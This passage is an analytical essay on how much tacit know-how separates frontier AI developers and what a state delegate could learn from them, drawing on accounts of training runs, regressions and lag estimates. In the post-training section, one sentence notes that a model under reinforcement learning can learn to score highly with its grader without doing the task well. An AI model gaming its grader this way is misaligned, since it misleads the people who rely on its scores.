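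Formulas may take over part of this work. Two automatic methods that Hugging Face tried in earlier projects mostly assigned larger shares to whatever data it had most of. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026) tests a newer method, which trains the model on an equal mixture of five sources for the first fifth of a run, then trains a small add-on to the model for each source and blends the add-ons in 20 different proportions. A regression on the results sets the mixture for the rest of the run. The largest model in the paper's pretraining tests had about 530 million weights, so it is too early to say whether the method can replace an experienced person's choices at the frontier.

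### Small trials and what they predict

Developers settle most choices by running small trials, called ablations, in which they change one thing and keep everything else the same. Hugging Face ran more than 100 trials for SmolLM3. Its standard trial used a model with 1 billion weights and took about a day and a half on eight H100s. Trials and debugging together took 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Testing every idea on Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, would have taken too much compute, so the Chinese developer Moonshot ran some of its trials on a model with 3 billion.

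The results are often compact insights. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists conclusions such as "Llama3 tokenizer is the best" (a tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens). A conclusion that can take days of computing to reach takes seconds to repeat. Marin publishes its conclusions, but a closed developer must have a much longer list that it keeps private, and an engineer could reveal an item from it without noticing.

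Some of the items will be wrong. In Hugging Face's trials, a newer optimiser called Muon beat the standard one, AdamW, on a model with 1 billion weights. (An optimiser is the procedure for adjusting the weights at each step.) At 3 billion weights, runs with Muon broke down more often, and the company went back to AdamW. It later found a bug in its own software that may have caused the trouble, but never confirmed this. A delegate who had heard in the meantime that Muon failed at 3 billion weights would have taken home a lesson that might have been false. Kimi K2 was trained with a version of Muon.

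Nobody can test every combination, so experience helps people decide which trials to run and how far to trust the results. Hugging Face's rule of thumb is to expect a change that hurts a small model to hurt a large one too, and to run a longer trial of a change that helps before relying on it.

Predicting a large run's results from small runs is now largely explicit. Developers fit curves, known as scaling laws, to the results of small runs and extend them to larger ones. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, announced that Marin had published a forecast of the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, before training a model with 129 billion weights. Liang reported that the run did better than forecast. But a low loss doesn't guarantee a useful model. Hugging Face points out that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training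 on web pages because Wikipedia is easier to predict.

### Settings for the large run

The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step. If it is too high, the run breaks down, and if it is too low, the run wastes compute. Many learning rates are public, and they are similar. DeepSeek-V3 used a peak rate of 2.2 × 10^-4, and Kimi K2 and SmolLM3 both used 2 × 10^-4. DeepSeek has also published a method for estimating good settings from the size of a run. DeepSeek found that performance stays close to the best across a wide range of settings, so an outsider who gets them roughly right loses little.

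Choosing a learning rate from trial results still takes some judgement. In Hugging Face's trials, a rate of 3 × 10^-4 did slightly better than the one its engineers chose. They took the lower rate because they thought the higher one was more likely to cause instability over a run a hundred times as long as the trial.

Most teams don't choose everything from scratch. Moonshot started Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3's design, and the Chinese developer Qwen started its first models from Llama's. Hugging Face explains that a team that starts from a proven design inherits the results of other people's debugging. Similarly, the laser physicists who copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode solved their problem whether or not anyone had explained the frame to them. A state that downloads an open-weight model with its published settings gets a good deal of know-how without meeting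 anybody.

### Thousands of chips

A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide the model and the data among many. The methods and software are public, but Barnett's catalogue suggests that practice may be harder to get, because it requires a cluster. Six of the nine innovations in this category needed almost no computation in total, since the inventors only had to run a few steps to see whether the method worked. But testing them still took a lot of hardware at once, in one case the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

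Chips and cables often fail in large training runs. When Meta trained OPT-175B on about 1,000 chips over two months in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. They published their logbook, which was then a rare record of such problems. Two years later, Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Software handled all but three without much human attention. By then, Meta's engineers had automated much of what the OPT team did by hand.

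Hugging Face's account describes problems that this kind of automation does not catch. Training slowed sharply within hours of the start of SmolLM3's main run, which used 384 chips. The storage system was deleting local copies of the training data to make room for other teams' files, then fetching the data again. The engineers moved the data onto each machine and kept a spare machine loaded with a copy, but the slowdowns continued. This time the cause was the program that feeds data to the chips. It built an index that grew with the planned length of the run, and every trial had been too short to reveal the problem.

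They replaced the program, and the loss became noisier. This reminded them of a bug from a few years earlier, in which the software had shuffled documents but not the passages within a batch. They checked and found that the new program was reading long files straight through, so one bad file could fill a whole batch.

The worst fault surfaced after 1 trillion tokens. The loss looked normal, but the model was scoring lower than its predecessor had at the same point in training, even though the predecessor had little more than half as many weights. The engineers had already tested nearly every other difference between the two runs, so they suspected how they had split the new model across pairs of chips. Both chips in each pair were using the same random seed, so the two parts of the model started out correlated when they should have been independent. The team found and fixed the fault within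 a day of noticing the gap.

Each of these remedies is easy to pass on once somebody has found it. "Give each chip its own seed" is as simple an instruction as "keep that wire short". Through experience, the team had learned to distrust a curve that looked fine, to keep old checkpoints (saved copies of a model) for comparison, and to recognise a fault from years before. Hearing about the seed would help a visitor avoid that bug but wouldn't make them better at finding the next one.

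### A loss spike in mid-run

The training of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model is a good example of how engineers deal with a run that starts to go wrong. The loss should fall fairly steadily during training. In a loss spike, it suddenly jumps, then either returns to its earlier path or stays too high.

For about 70,000 steps the run went roughly as expected. The loss spiked many more times than it had for Marin's earlier model with 8 billion weights, but it soon recovered each time. While the run was still going, Marin's engineers wrote that some outsiders had told them it was already doomed, and that others they trusted had said privately that it was probably fine. The engineers had some reason to believe the second group, because the model was well ahead of their earlier ones for the same amount of compute.

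They added more measurements and noticed that unusually large updates to the weights came before unusually large gradients (the values used to work out which way to move each weight), and that large gradients came before spikes. At step 56,400 they cut the maximum size of the gradient to a fifth of its previous value. At about step 72,200 they began to trim any update much larger than the recent average. On a tip from an outside researcher, they also copied a feature of the OLMo software that skips such updates. These measures made the spikes milder but did not stop them. The engineers also accidentally turned the trimming off for several thousand steps.

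Around step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the loss jumped and did not settle back to its old level. The jump was small, but it was the kind everyone had warned the engineers about. They could go back to an earlier checkpoint and try to get past the problem, change the optimiser, or change the model's design and either start again or keep the weights they had.

They tried the less drastic options first. Skipping the step that had caused the jump didn't help. Rebuilding the optimiser state from the last good checkpoint stopped the spikes for a few thousand steps, but then they returned. Muon looked excellent for a while, but then the loss began to climb.

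A small design change called QK-Norm stopped the spikes entirely. A language model determines which earlier tokens matter by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If the weights that produce them keep growing, the products become extreme. According to *QK-Clip*, which explains a related remedy for models trained with Muon, the effects range from one wasted component to the collapse of the run. QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys before the model multiplies them. Marin's engineers inserted it into the half-trained model, kept the weights, and raised the learning rate from a low level over 1,000 steps. The loss got worse at first, then recovered after 6.5 billion tokens by one of their accounts and about 10 billion by the other.

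Other teams had already published QK-Norm, and Marin's engineers had known about it from the start. They considered using it but left it out because their smaller model and a trial of a larger one had both been stable without it. They later attributed this decision to "hubris". They also noted that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so it may be unnecessary when the other settings are right.

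An engineer who had already lost a run in this way would probably have given the published warning more weight, and might have stopped treating the symptoms much sooner. With that experience, the team would have known how far a known fact applied to its own model, which is hard to learn from a conversation. A delegate who had heard the same mix of alarming and reassuring advice that Marin received would have had no good way to decide which to follow.

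DeepSeek met a similar problem at a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that going back to an earlier checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised parts. The developers traced the spikes to extreme values in these parts, which the router seemed to make worse. They found two remedies. The first stops the router and the rest of the model from updating in step, and the second limits certain internal values to between -10 and 10. Software now detects a spike, goes back a short way, applies the first remedy for a time and then returns to normal training.

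*DeepSeek V4*, an independent summary of the report, adds that DeepSeek admits it has no settled theory of why the remedies work. DeepSeek seems to be in a similar position to the weapons designers, whose codes gave the right answer for reasons nobody knew. DeepSeek turned what its engineers learned by trial and error into software without first having to understand why it worked. Some other developers now report whole runs without spikes, so this particular skill may not stay scarce for much longer.

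### Post-training

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons and uses tools. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

The work consists of many short experiments. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a newsletter article, describes how the Allen Institute for AI made Tülu 3, a set of post-trained models, between July and November 2024. The team used 100 to 600 chips at a time and ran at least 80% of the experiments on its smallest model. It evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, most of them from experiments. Interconnects estimates that two to four engineers could apply the finished recipe, and that going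 beyond what is known takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

Some of the knowledge comes only from using the model. Hugging Face's staff noticed a problem with SmolLM3 by talking to unfinished versions of it. A bug had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave) from the training data, and this had not shown up in the test scores. Reinforcement learning needs similar attention because a model can learn to get high scores from the grader without doing the task well. People who have watched this happen have learned what to look for in a model's answers, which they could not have learned from the scores.

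The public record is thinner for post-training than for pretraining. Barnett left post-training out of his catalogue. *Olmo 3* includes the data for its reinforcement learning, but Interconnects says that frontier laboratories judge their models on hundreds of tests, against about ten for Tülu 3, and that nobody has established how best to do this. A short remark about post-training could therefore be more useful than one about learning rates. For example, the summary of *DeepSeek-V4* says that DeepSeek replaced a single stage of mixed reinforcement learning with a method that trains several specialist models and uses them to teach a final model. DeepSeek published this change, but an engineer at a closed developer could reveal a similar one in a sentence.

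### Stopping, restarting or carrying on

Hugging Face threw away 1 trillion tokens of training when it found the seed bug, because its engineers reasoned that the model had started out wrong and would probably end up no better than its predecessor, at almost twice the cost. Marin's engineers kept a model with a known flaw after 2.7 trillion tokens of training, because they thought most of what it had learned would survive the repair. Both decisions look right, but a rule such as "restart if you find a serious fault" would have supported only Hugging Face's.

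Marin had less luck near the end of its run. The training loss shifted and stayed at its new level, while the loss on separate validation text hardly changed. The engineers concluded that the data had changed and the model was fine. Their shuffling was so weak that similar documents were arriving together. The model also scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on a well-known mathematics test, because the training data contained copies of the test questions in a different format, which made the model worse at the standard version. The team went back 32,000 steps, discarded about 1 trillion tokens of training, and repeated the stage with better shuffling and cleaner data.

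Anyone could learn from this that a shift in training loss alone points to the data. It is harder to tell whether a bad score comes from a measurement problem or a bad model. Marin's engineers weren't sure, because the model also did poorly on another mathematics test that they had no reason to think had leaked.

A team may start a large training run without a fixed plan. Marin's team started its first model without fully knowing the best recipe and expected to change course during the run. Interconnects advises managers to expect some runs to fail and not to overreact along the way. Hugging Face tells teams to set a deadline for trials and then start training, because there is always another setting to test.

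### Deciding which improvements go in

A large developer always has more ideas than it can use. According to Interconnects, which draws partly on private conversations with leaders of frontier laboratories, a developer makes only a few large pretraining runs a year, and every improvement has to go into one of them. A company can add people to collect data, build tests or write software, but it can't easily expand the group that makes the final decisions on design and data, because improvements that work separately may not work together.

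Interconnects describes organisations that do plenty of good research but fail to combine it into a strong model. Senior managers may insist that their own teams contribute something, or order a technical choice that the experiments don't support. Successful laboratories keep the core team small and base decisions on experimental results. But laboratories don't share the skill of managing "yolo runs", in which a team bets a large run on changes it has not fully tested.

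This know-how seems the hardest to write down. A company could publish its organisation chart and its rules for accepting a change, but people learn whose results to trust and when to refuse a colleague's favourite idea by going through several runs together. Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing" discipline and says that a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that does so every year. The evidence is mostly the impressions of people who train models, who may overrate the importance of what they are good at, as the weapons designers may have done.

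Perhaps only a few people need this experience. Hugging Face thinks two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, and Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that on most days one person kept Marin's run going. Both cases involve known recipes and free software, and Marin also had plenty of outside advice. A frontier developer trying something new probably needs more people.

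### From people into code, logs and models

AI agents, which write code and run experiments with little supervision, are changing where this knowledge is kept. An engineer can leave a lot unsaid when she asks a colleague to test an idea, but for an agent she usually has to write down what to change, what would count as success and when to give up. If the agent makes a mistake because it lacks some unwritten rule, she adds the rule to its instructions. The agent leaves behind code, settings and a log of what it tried, including what failed. The developer can also train its next model on these logs, so that some of the know-how ends up in the weights.

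Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of this work AI now does. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Since people still do most of the steering, a visitor would still find people there whose judgement is worth listening to.

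Agents might eventually put some of that judgement into words as well. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics tutors. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and identified three steps they follow when a pupil makes a mistake. Cho and colleagues gave 320 tutoring conversations to GPT-4o, with novices' and experts' replies to each mistake, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. They then gave 456 people who had never tutored mathematics one of these sets of rules or none, and had GPT-4o score their replies out of ten.

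Without rules, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. The steps from the interviews reduced the gap to 0.43, and the rules that GPT-4o had drawn from the conversations eliminated it. Rules that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations worked no better than the steps from the interviews, so the improvement came from the record of what experts had done.

This is encouraging for codifying expertise, but the effect was narrow. The model's rules made the novices' replies kinder, largely through instructions to acknowledge the pupil's effort, but not significantly more useful than the experts' own steps had. A language model also scored the replies. Tutoring produces hundreds of short, comparable cases, whereas a developer makes only a few large runs a year. Small trials and post-training experiments are numerous enough that the method might work, and agents already log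 them.

Earlier in the year, Collins and Thorne (2026) had argued in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that new knowledge takes shape in conversation within closed groups of experts, and that language models, which learn from text, cannot or at least do not yet take part. Harry Collins, whose laser study shaped this debate, asked a few physicists from one such group, who study gravitational waves, whether they would follow up a paper critical of their methods. The paper looked professional, but they all chose to ignore it. Some had never heard of the author or the journal, and some thought the style was wrong. They had learned what to take seriously during their training and by talking to each other.

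They make an exception for fields in which researchers agree so completely on their methods that progress means solving set puzzles, and machines can contribute there. Testing a range of learning rates looks like this kind of work, but deciding whether a spike is serious does not, judging by the contradictory advice Marin received.

Their objection is weaker for a developer's own agents than for public models. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who know each other as a continuation of conversation, and a developer could give its agents all of these, along with transcripts of meetings. The agents would still have only the group's record, but it would be much fuller than any published paper. Chuma and colleagues make a related point about systems that search for mathematical proofs. In these systems, the sense of which path to try has moved into the weights, so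 it is now stored in a file, but it remains tacit because nobody can state it there either.

A visitor will therefore have less to learn from people. Engineers who leave the experiments to agents may understand the details less well. Chuma and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without AI. If a delegate asks such an engineer why a run uses a certain setting, the engineer may only be able to say that the agents tested it and it performed best.

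The other consequence is that outsiders could copy or rebuild more of the know-how. A folder of agent instructions and experiment logs may come close to the classified textbook in which the designer tried and failed to record his judgement, and a spy or a departing employee could take it in minutes. Weights trained on those logs would be even more valuable. A host that worries mainly about what its engineers say to visitors would then be focusing on the wrong risk, particularly if it gives delegates accounts on the systems that store the logs.

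A state can also use AI agents built on a capable open-weight model to rediscover knowledge the project hasn't shared. The agents can read everything in Barnett's catalogue, write the code and run the trials. They don't have access to the conversations inside the project, where Collins and Thorne think new knowledge takes shape, but a delegate might have heard some of them. A remark about which of two methods the host had kept would save the agents many experiments, and they could check whether it was true. They would still need chips. The trials and debugging for SmolLM3, a very small model by current standards, took the equivalent of 384 H100s for more than two weeks.

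## How much of the difference between AI developers is know-how

A state with agents, open-weight models and enough chips would mainly lack what the leading developers have learned and kept to themselves. Nobody has directly measured how far behind this would leave it. Researchers have measured things that know-how affects, such as how well a company turns compute into test scores, how many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and what firms gain by hiring other firms' experts. All of these figures also reflect other factors, which often account for more of the result than know-how does.

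### A regression on 809 models

The most thorough attempt comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They gathered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with an estimate of each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fitted this equation:

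ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

- y is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which allows for the fact that no model can score more than 100%. β₀ is a constant.
- c is training compute, at six operations per weight per token. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2.
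- δ depends only on when the model came out. It stands for progress that the whole field shared, and it takes one value for each of three periods of nine to twelve months.
- ν depends only on who made the model. This is the "secret sauce" of the title. Ten well-known developers have a value each, and Mertens and colleagues grouped the rest by size, with small developers as the baseline.
- ε is the remainder, meaning how far a model did better or worse than its compute, date and maker would predict.

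To convert any of the last three terms into a compute efficiency factor, divide it by β and raise 10 to the result. For the last period, δ is 0.69, which gives a factor of about 7.5. This means a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a similar model from late 2024. The company factors, all relative to small developers, run from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 60 for Microsoft and Nvidia. The remainder varies widely even within one company. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for release date and developer.

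Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and company effects explain 14%. Nearly half of the variation remains unexplained. The company share depends on which models are included, and the paper gives slightly inconsistent ranges for it: 14 to 18% in the introduction and 14 to 34% in the results.

The headline finding, that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and split each score into its components. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. They also compared the smallest models from major developers that could score at least 15%, Google's Flan-UL2 at the start and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later. The table shows how much each component added to the log-odds.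 The first column does not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Component | Best model, Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%, Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which alone would have more than accounted for the improvement. In the second comparison, compute fell 50-fold but the score barely changed, and company effects made up for as much of the lost compute as shared progress did. If company effects are mostly know-how, a state could use what it learned to build a decent model with little compute, but that knowledge would do little to help it reach the frontier.

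### What a company effect contains

Mertens and colleagues count every lasting advantage of a company as secret sauce, including high-quality datasets and teacher models (larger models whose output helps to train a smaller one). A visitor can't take either of these away in memory, so secret sauce may overstate how much know-how a visitor could pick up.

Synthetic data and existing larger models seem to matter a lot for the two companies with the largest effects, Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft's small Phi models learned partly from synthetic text, and *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, mentions them as an example of how such data can save compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left. The compute figure for Minitron corresponds to only about 100 billion tokens, roughly a hundredth of what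 SmolLM3 was trained on, because it leaves out the training of the larger model. A team with all the knowledge of Nvidia's engineers but no large model to cut down could not have repeated this with anything like as little compute.

The estimates are close to useless for the developers that a state would most like to learn from. OpenAI's effect converts to about ten times the efficiency of a small developer, but the standard error is nearly as large as the effect, so the data are compatible with no advantage or with one of several hundredfold. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as imprecise. These companies do not publish how much compute they use, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. When they reran the analysis without the models that relied on those estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model of the last period, and compute was still the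 largest source of improvement at the frontier.

The 41-fold spread within companies makes it harder to interpret company effects as know-how. Colleagues at one developer presumably share most of what they know, yet their models differ almost as much as Microsoft differs from a small developer. Some of the models may have specialised in things that MMLU-Pro does not test, and some may have been failed experiments. But part of the spread could also be know-how, because ν is a single number for two and a half years, and anything a company learned during that time is counted in the remainder instead. The share due to know-how could therefore be higher or lower than 14%.

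The compute term also reflects some know-how. A developer that can't keep a training run going through hundreds of hardware failures does not finish a run on 16,000 chips, so it never enters the data as a model with a very large c. The regression therefore measures the effect of compute only among developers that managed to use it. Investors also tend to fund chips for companies that already look competent, so know-how and compute rise together. For both reasons, the regression does not show that a state could get GPT-4.5 by buying 5,000 times as many chips without learning anything.

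The 80 to 90% figure concerns how the best models became so much better than their predecessors, not how developers differ from each other. If two developers have equal compute, any difference between them must come from data, know-how and luck.

The leading AI developers seem to be close in ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of ability. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other. They concluded that the leading laboratories were probably a few months apart. However, developers with similarly able models could still differ a lot in know-how. If two developers each have ten useful techniques that the other lacks, their models could perform equally well, while a newcomer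 would lack all twenty techniques.

Another problem is that the Mertens data stop in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues had no figures for the compute these models use while reasoning. When they included the models, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale. Reasoning models get much of their ability from post-training, where developers publish least, so know-how may well count for more now than it did in this sample.

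### What an insider knows

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, tried to estimate in months how much better informed people are inside a frontier developer. He imagined being offered either a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, or a crystal ball that told him everything he would otherwise know n months later. He guessed that the two would be equally useful if n were 2.5, and the AI company staff he asked gave a similar median. The estimate is informal, and he says he would like somebody to do a proper survey.

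He made the estimate for himself, with the aim of learning things that help make AI go well. He thought the most useful inside information was about safety work, such as how companies train a model's character and react to signs of misalignment. He ranked early news of what models can do second and algorithms last, because he thought companies have few big algorithmic secrets and that such secrets rarely matter for safety. The second reason doesn't apply to a state that wants to train models, so the 2.5-month estimate may understate the value of what an insider could tell it.

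Some of his examples would have been very useful to a rival. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which say how to divide compute between a larger model and more data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months. Both insights are compact, at least in outline, and the second would have been valuable to any government with a laboratory. Shlegeris suspects that companies have fewer secrets this valuable today. If so, an insider's advantage is usually small but occasionally very large, and a figure of 2.5 months describes neither case well.

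A delegate probably learns less than an employee. Shlegeris estimates that working as a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outsider like himself and the company's chief executive. A delegate can't work there every day, use the internal systems or ask a colleague what went wrong with last week's run, as an employee can. Even employees don't see everything, because companies close some projects to most of their staff.

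Shlegeris, however, is unusually well informed for an outsider. He often talks to researchers at frontier developers, and occasionally one of them tells him something that sounds like an important leak. A civil servant who hears no such gossip would find much more of a briefing new, though specialists at home might not, since they probably hear some of the same rumours. On balance, 2.5 months looks high for a delegate unless the host has an unreleased advance comparable to o1.

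The advantage may also grow. Shlegeris expects that a developer would feel less pressure to release models if its AI systems were speeding up its own research and it was sure of its lead. Outsiders would then learn about its progress later, at a time when a two-month delay would put them further behind than it does now.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Shlegeris's main evidence that companies have little secret sauce is that open-weight models are not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached a given score and the day an open-weight model that scored the same had its weights made public. The scores came from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out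 on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model had replaced it by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagships were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind at release.

Open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. The lag is longer on some kinds of work, such as cyber. Barry reports a cyber lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests, whose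 questions are secret, and four to six on public ones. Developers of open-weight models may be preparing specifically for the public tests, in which case the shorter figures understate their lag.

These lags give some indication of how much secret know-how matters, since the makers of open-weight models match the leaders' models within half a year without access to their internal papers, but the lags have other causes too. Most of these developers have much less compute, and some of the delay must come from that. The lags are also measured from release dates, and a closed developer may have had a model of the same quality in private for months. One can at least reason about whether these two factors make the lag an overestimate or underestimate of missing know-how, but distillation is harder to account for.

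Distillation, in the loose current sense, means training a model on a large number of answers generated by a stronger one. The follower acquires some of the leader's results without learning how the leader got them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Around 4 billion were enough for a useful distillation of DeepSeek-R1. Epoch guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more for a narrow one such as mathematics.

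The followers may therefore be further behind in their own skill at finding better methods than in their scores, as Shlegeris also notes. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch estimates Kimi's training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and GPT-5's at eleven times as much, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that Moonshot had become far more efficient than OpenAI had been less than six months earlier. It seems more likely that Moonshot's engineers were learning from other people's models than that they knew better methods.

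Followers also gain from seeing what is possible, as the Soviet Union did. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Several developers also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. They did not need a seat on OpenAI's board to learn from a released product, and neither would a state's own laboratory. A delegate has an advantage only before release, or in learning what cannot be learned from the product.

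### People who change employers

If know-how is held partly by people, firms should benefit from hiring those who have it. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) found that they do in *AI Spillover is Different*, which used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to follow AI workers between some 16,000 American companies. Firms became more productive when they hired AI workers from companies that had invested heavily in AI, and the gain was two to three times the gain from hiring ordinary IT staff. It was large when the workers came from companies that had few layers of management and experimented constantly, and small otherwise.

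Wang and colleagues think that the first group of companies produces generalists, who see a project from the data through to what users do with the result. If they are right, delegates who see a project through escorted tours and prepared slides are even worse placed to gain that view than an employee confined to one department of a large bureaucracy.

In *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified about 2,000 of the most cited AI scientists and traced 22,000 of their doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers into jobs in the United States. Firms that hired them came to produce 8 to 13% more from the same labour and capital, and the effect grew over the years. The benefit of a single secret should come quickly and fade as others learn it, so the slow growth suggests that these people were contributing skill. It may also reflect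 their contacts or their success in training colleagues.

Both studies cover the whole economy. Most of the firms in them use AI or sell products that include it, and hardly any train frontier models. The studies support the general idea that people take AI knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they provide almost no evidence of how much of a frontier developer's lead an employee takes to a new firm.

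Meta provided a closer test of how much know-how matters when it tried to buy it in 2025, reportedly offering leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million each. That October it laid off more than 600 people from its AI division, which Wang and colleagues cite as a sign that having the best people is not enough. Then in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored 155.3, and GPT-5.4, released one month earlier, scored 156.1. The margins of error are several points wide, so the three are practically level.

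Meta's hiring appears to have worked within about nine months. Nobody outside Meta can say how much the new people contributed, since the company also had an experienced staff and some of the largest clusters in the world. Meta is close to the best case for acquiring know-how because it paid for whole careers' worth of experience, put the newcomers in charge of training runs and gave them all the chips they could use. A state that sends a delegate to board meetings does none of this. If it wanted the know-how badly enough, it might do better to offer jobs to a few of the host's engineers, which would be an unfriendly act but would cost less than many ways of paying for a seat.

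Lawsuits offer little evidence about know-how because they tend to concern documents. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees over trade secrets. According to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft of trade secrets* (2026), Apple alleges that one of them kept a company laptop and used a bug to get into Apple's network, where he downloaded dozens of confidential files about hardware. Apple later said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, as Law360 reported in *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. By mid-October OpenAI was alleging that one of its own former employees had taken files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

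These are allegations, and Apple's are about consumer devices rather than training. More generally, knowledge carried in memory doesn't leave a trace the way a download does. An engineer who moves to a rival and remembers that a certain method failed has taken something valuable, but his old employer would struggle to prove it and may never find out. The same is true of a delegate, so a host that judged its losses by the leaks it could prove would probably miss most of the compact insights.

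### Converting know-how into time

Suppose the value of a piece of know-how could be measured, and it let a developer reach a given performance with half the compute. The time a rival without it would need to make up the difference depends on how fast the rival's own efficiency improves as the whole field publishes better methods and data.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed performance in pretraining halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If know-how has a compute efficiency factor of k, a rival who merely keeps pace with the field makes up for it in

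8 × log₂(k) months,

where log₂(k) is the number of halvings that k represents. A factor of 1.25 is worth about 2.6 months, a factor of 2 is worth 8, and a factor of 4 is worth 16.

The 8-month estimate uses data that end in 2023, and most newer estimates are faster. In the later paper that put all models on one scale, Ho and colleagues got a central estimate of a sixfold fall per year, although their results ranged from no fall to fiftyfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated 3.5-fold, on a measure that includes post-training. After reviewing the literature, Epoch AI's essayist gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI. It covers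 models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages. The table applies the formula with the halving time from each estimate in place of the 8 months.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Halving time (months) | Months for k = 1.25 | Months for k = 2 | Months for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 3× | 8 | 2.6 | 8 | 16 |
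| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | 3.5× | 6.6 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 13 |
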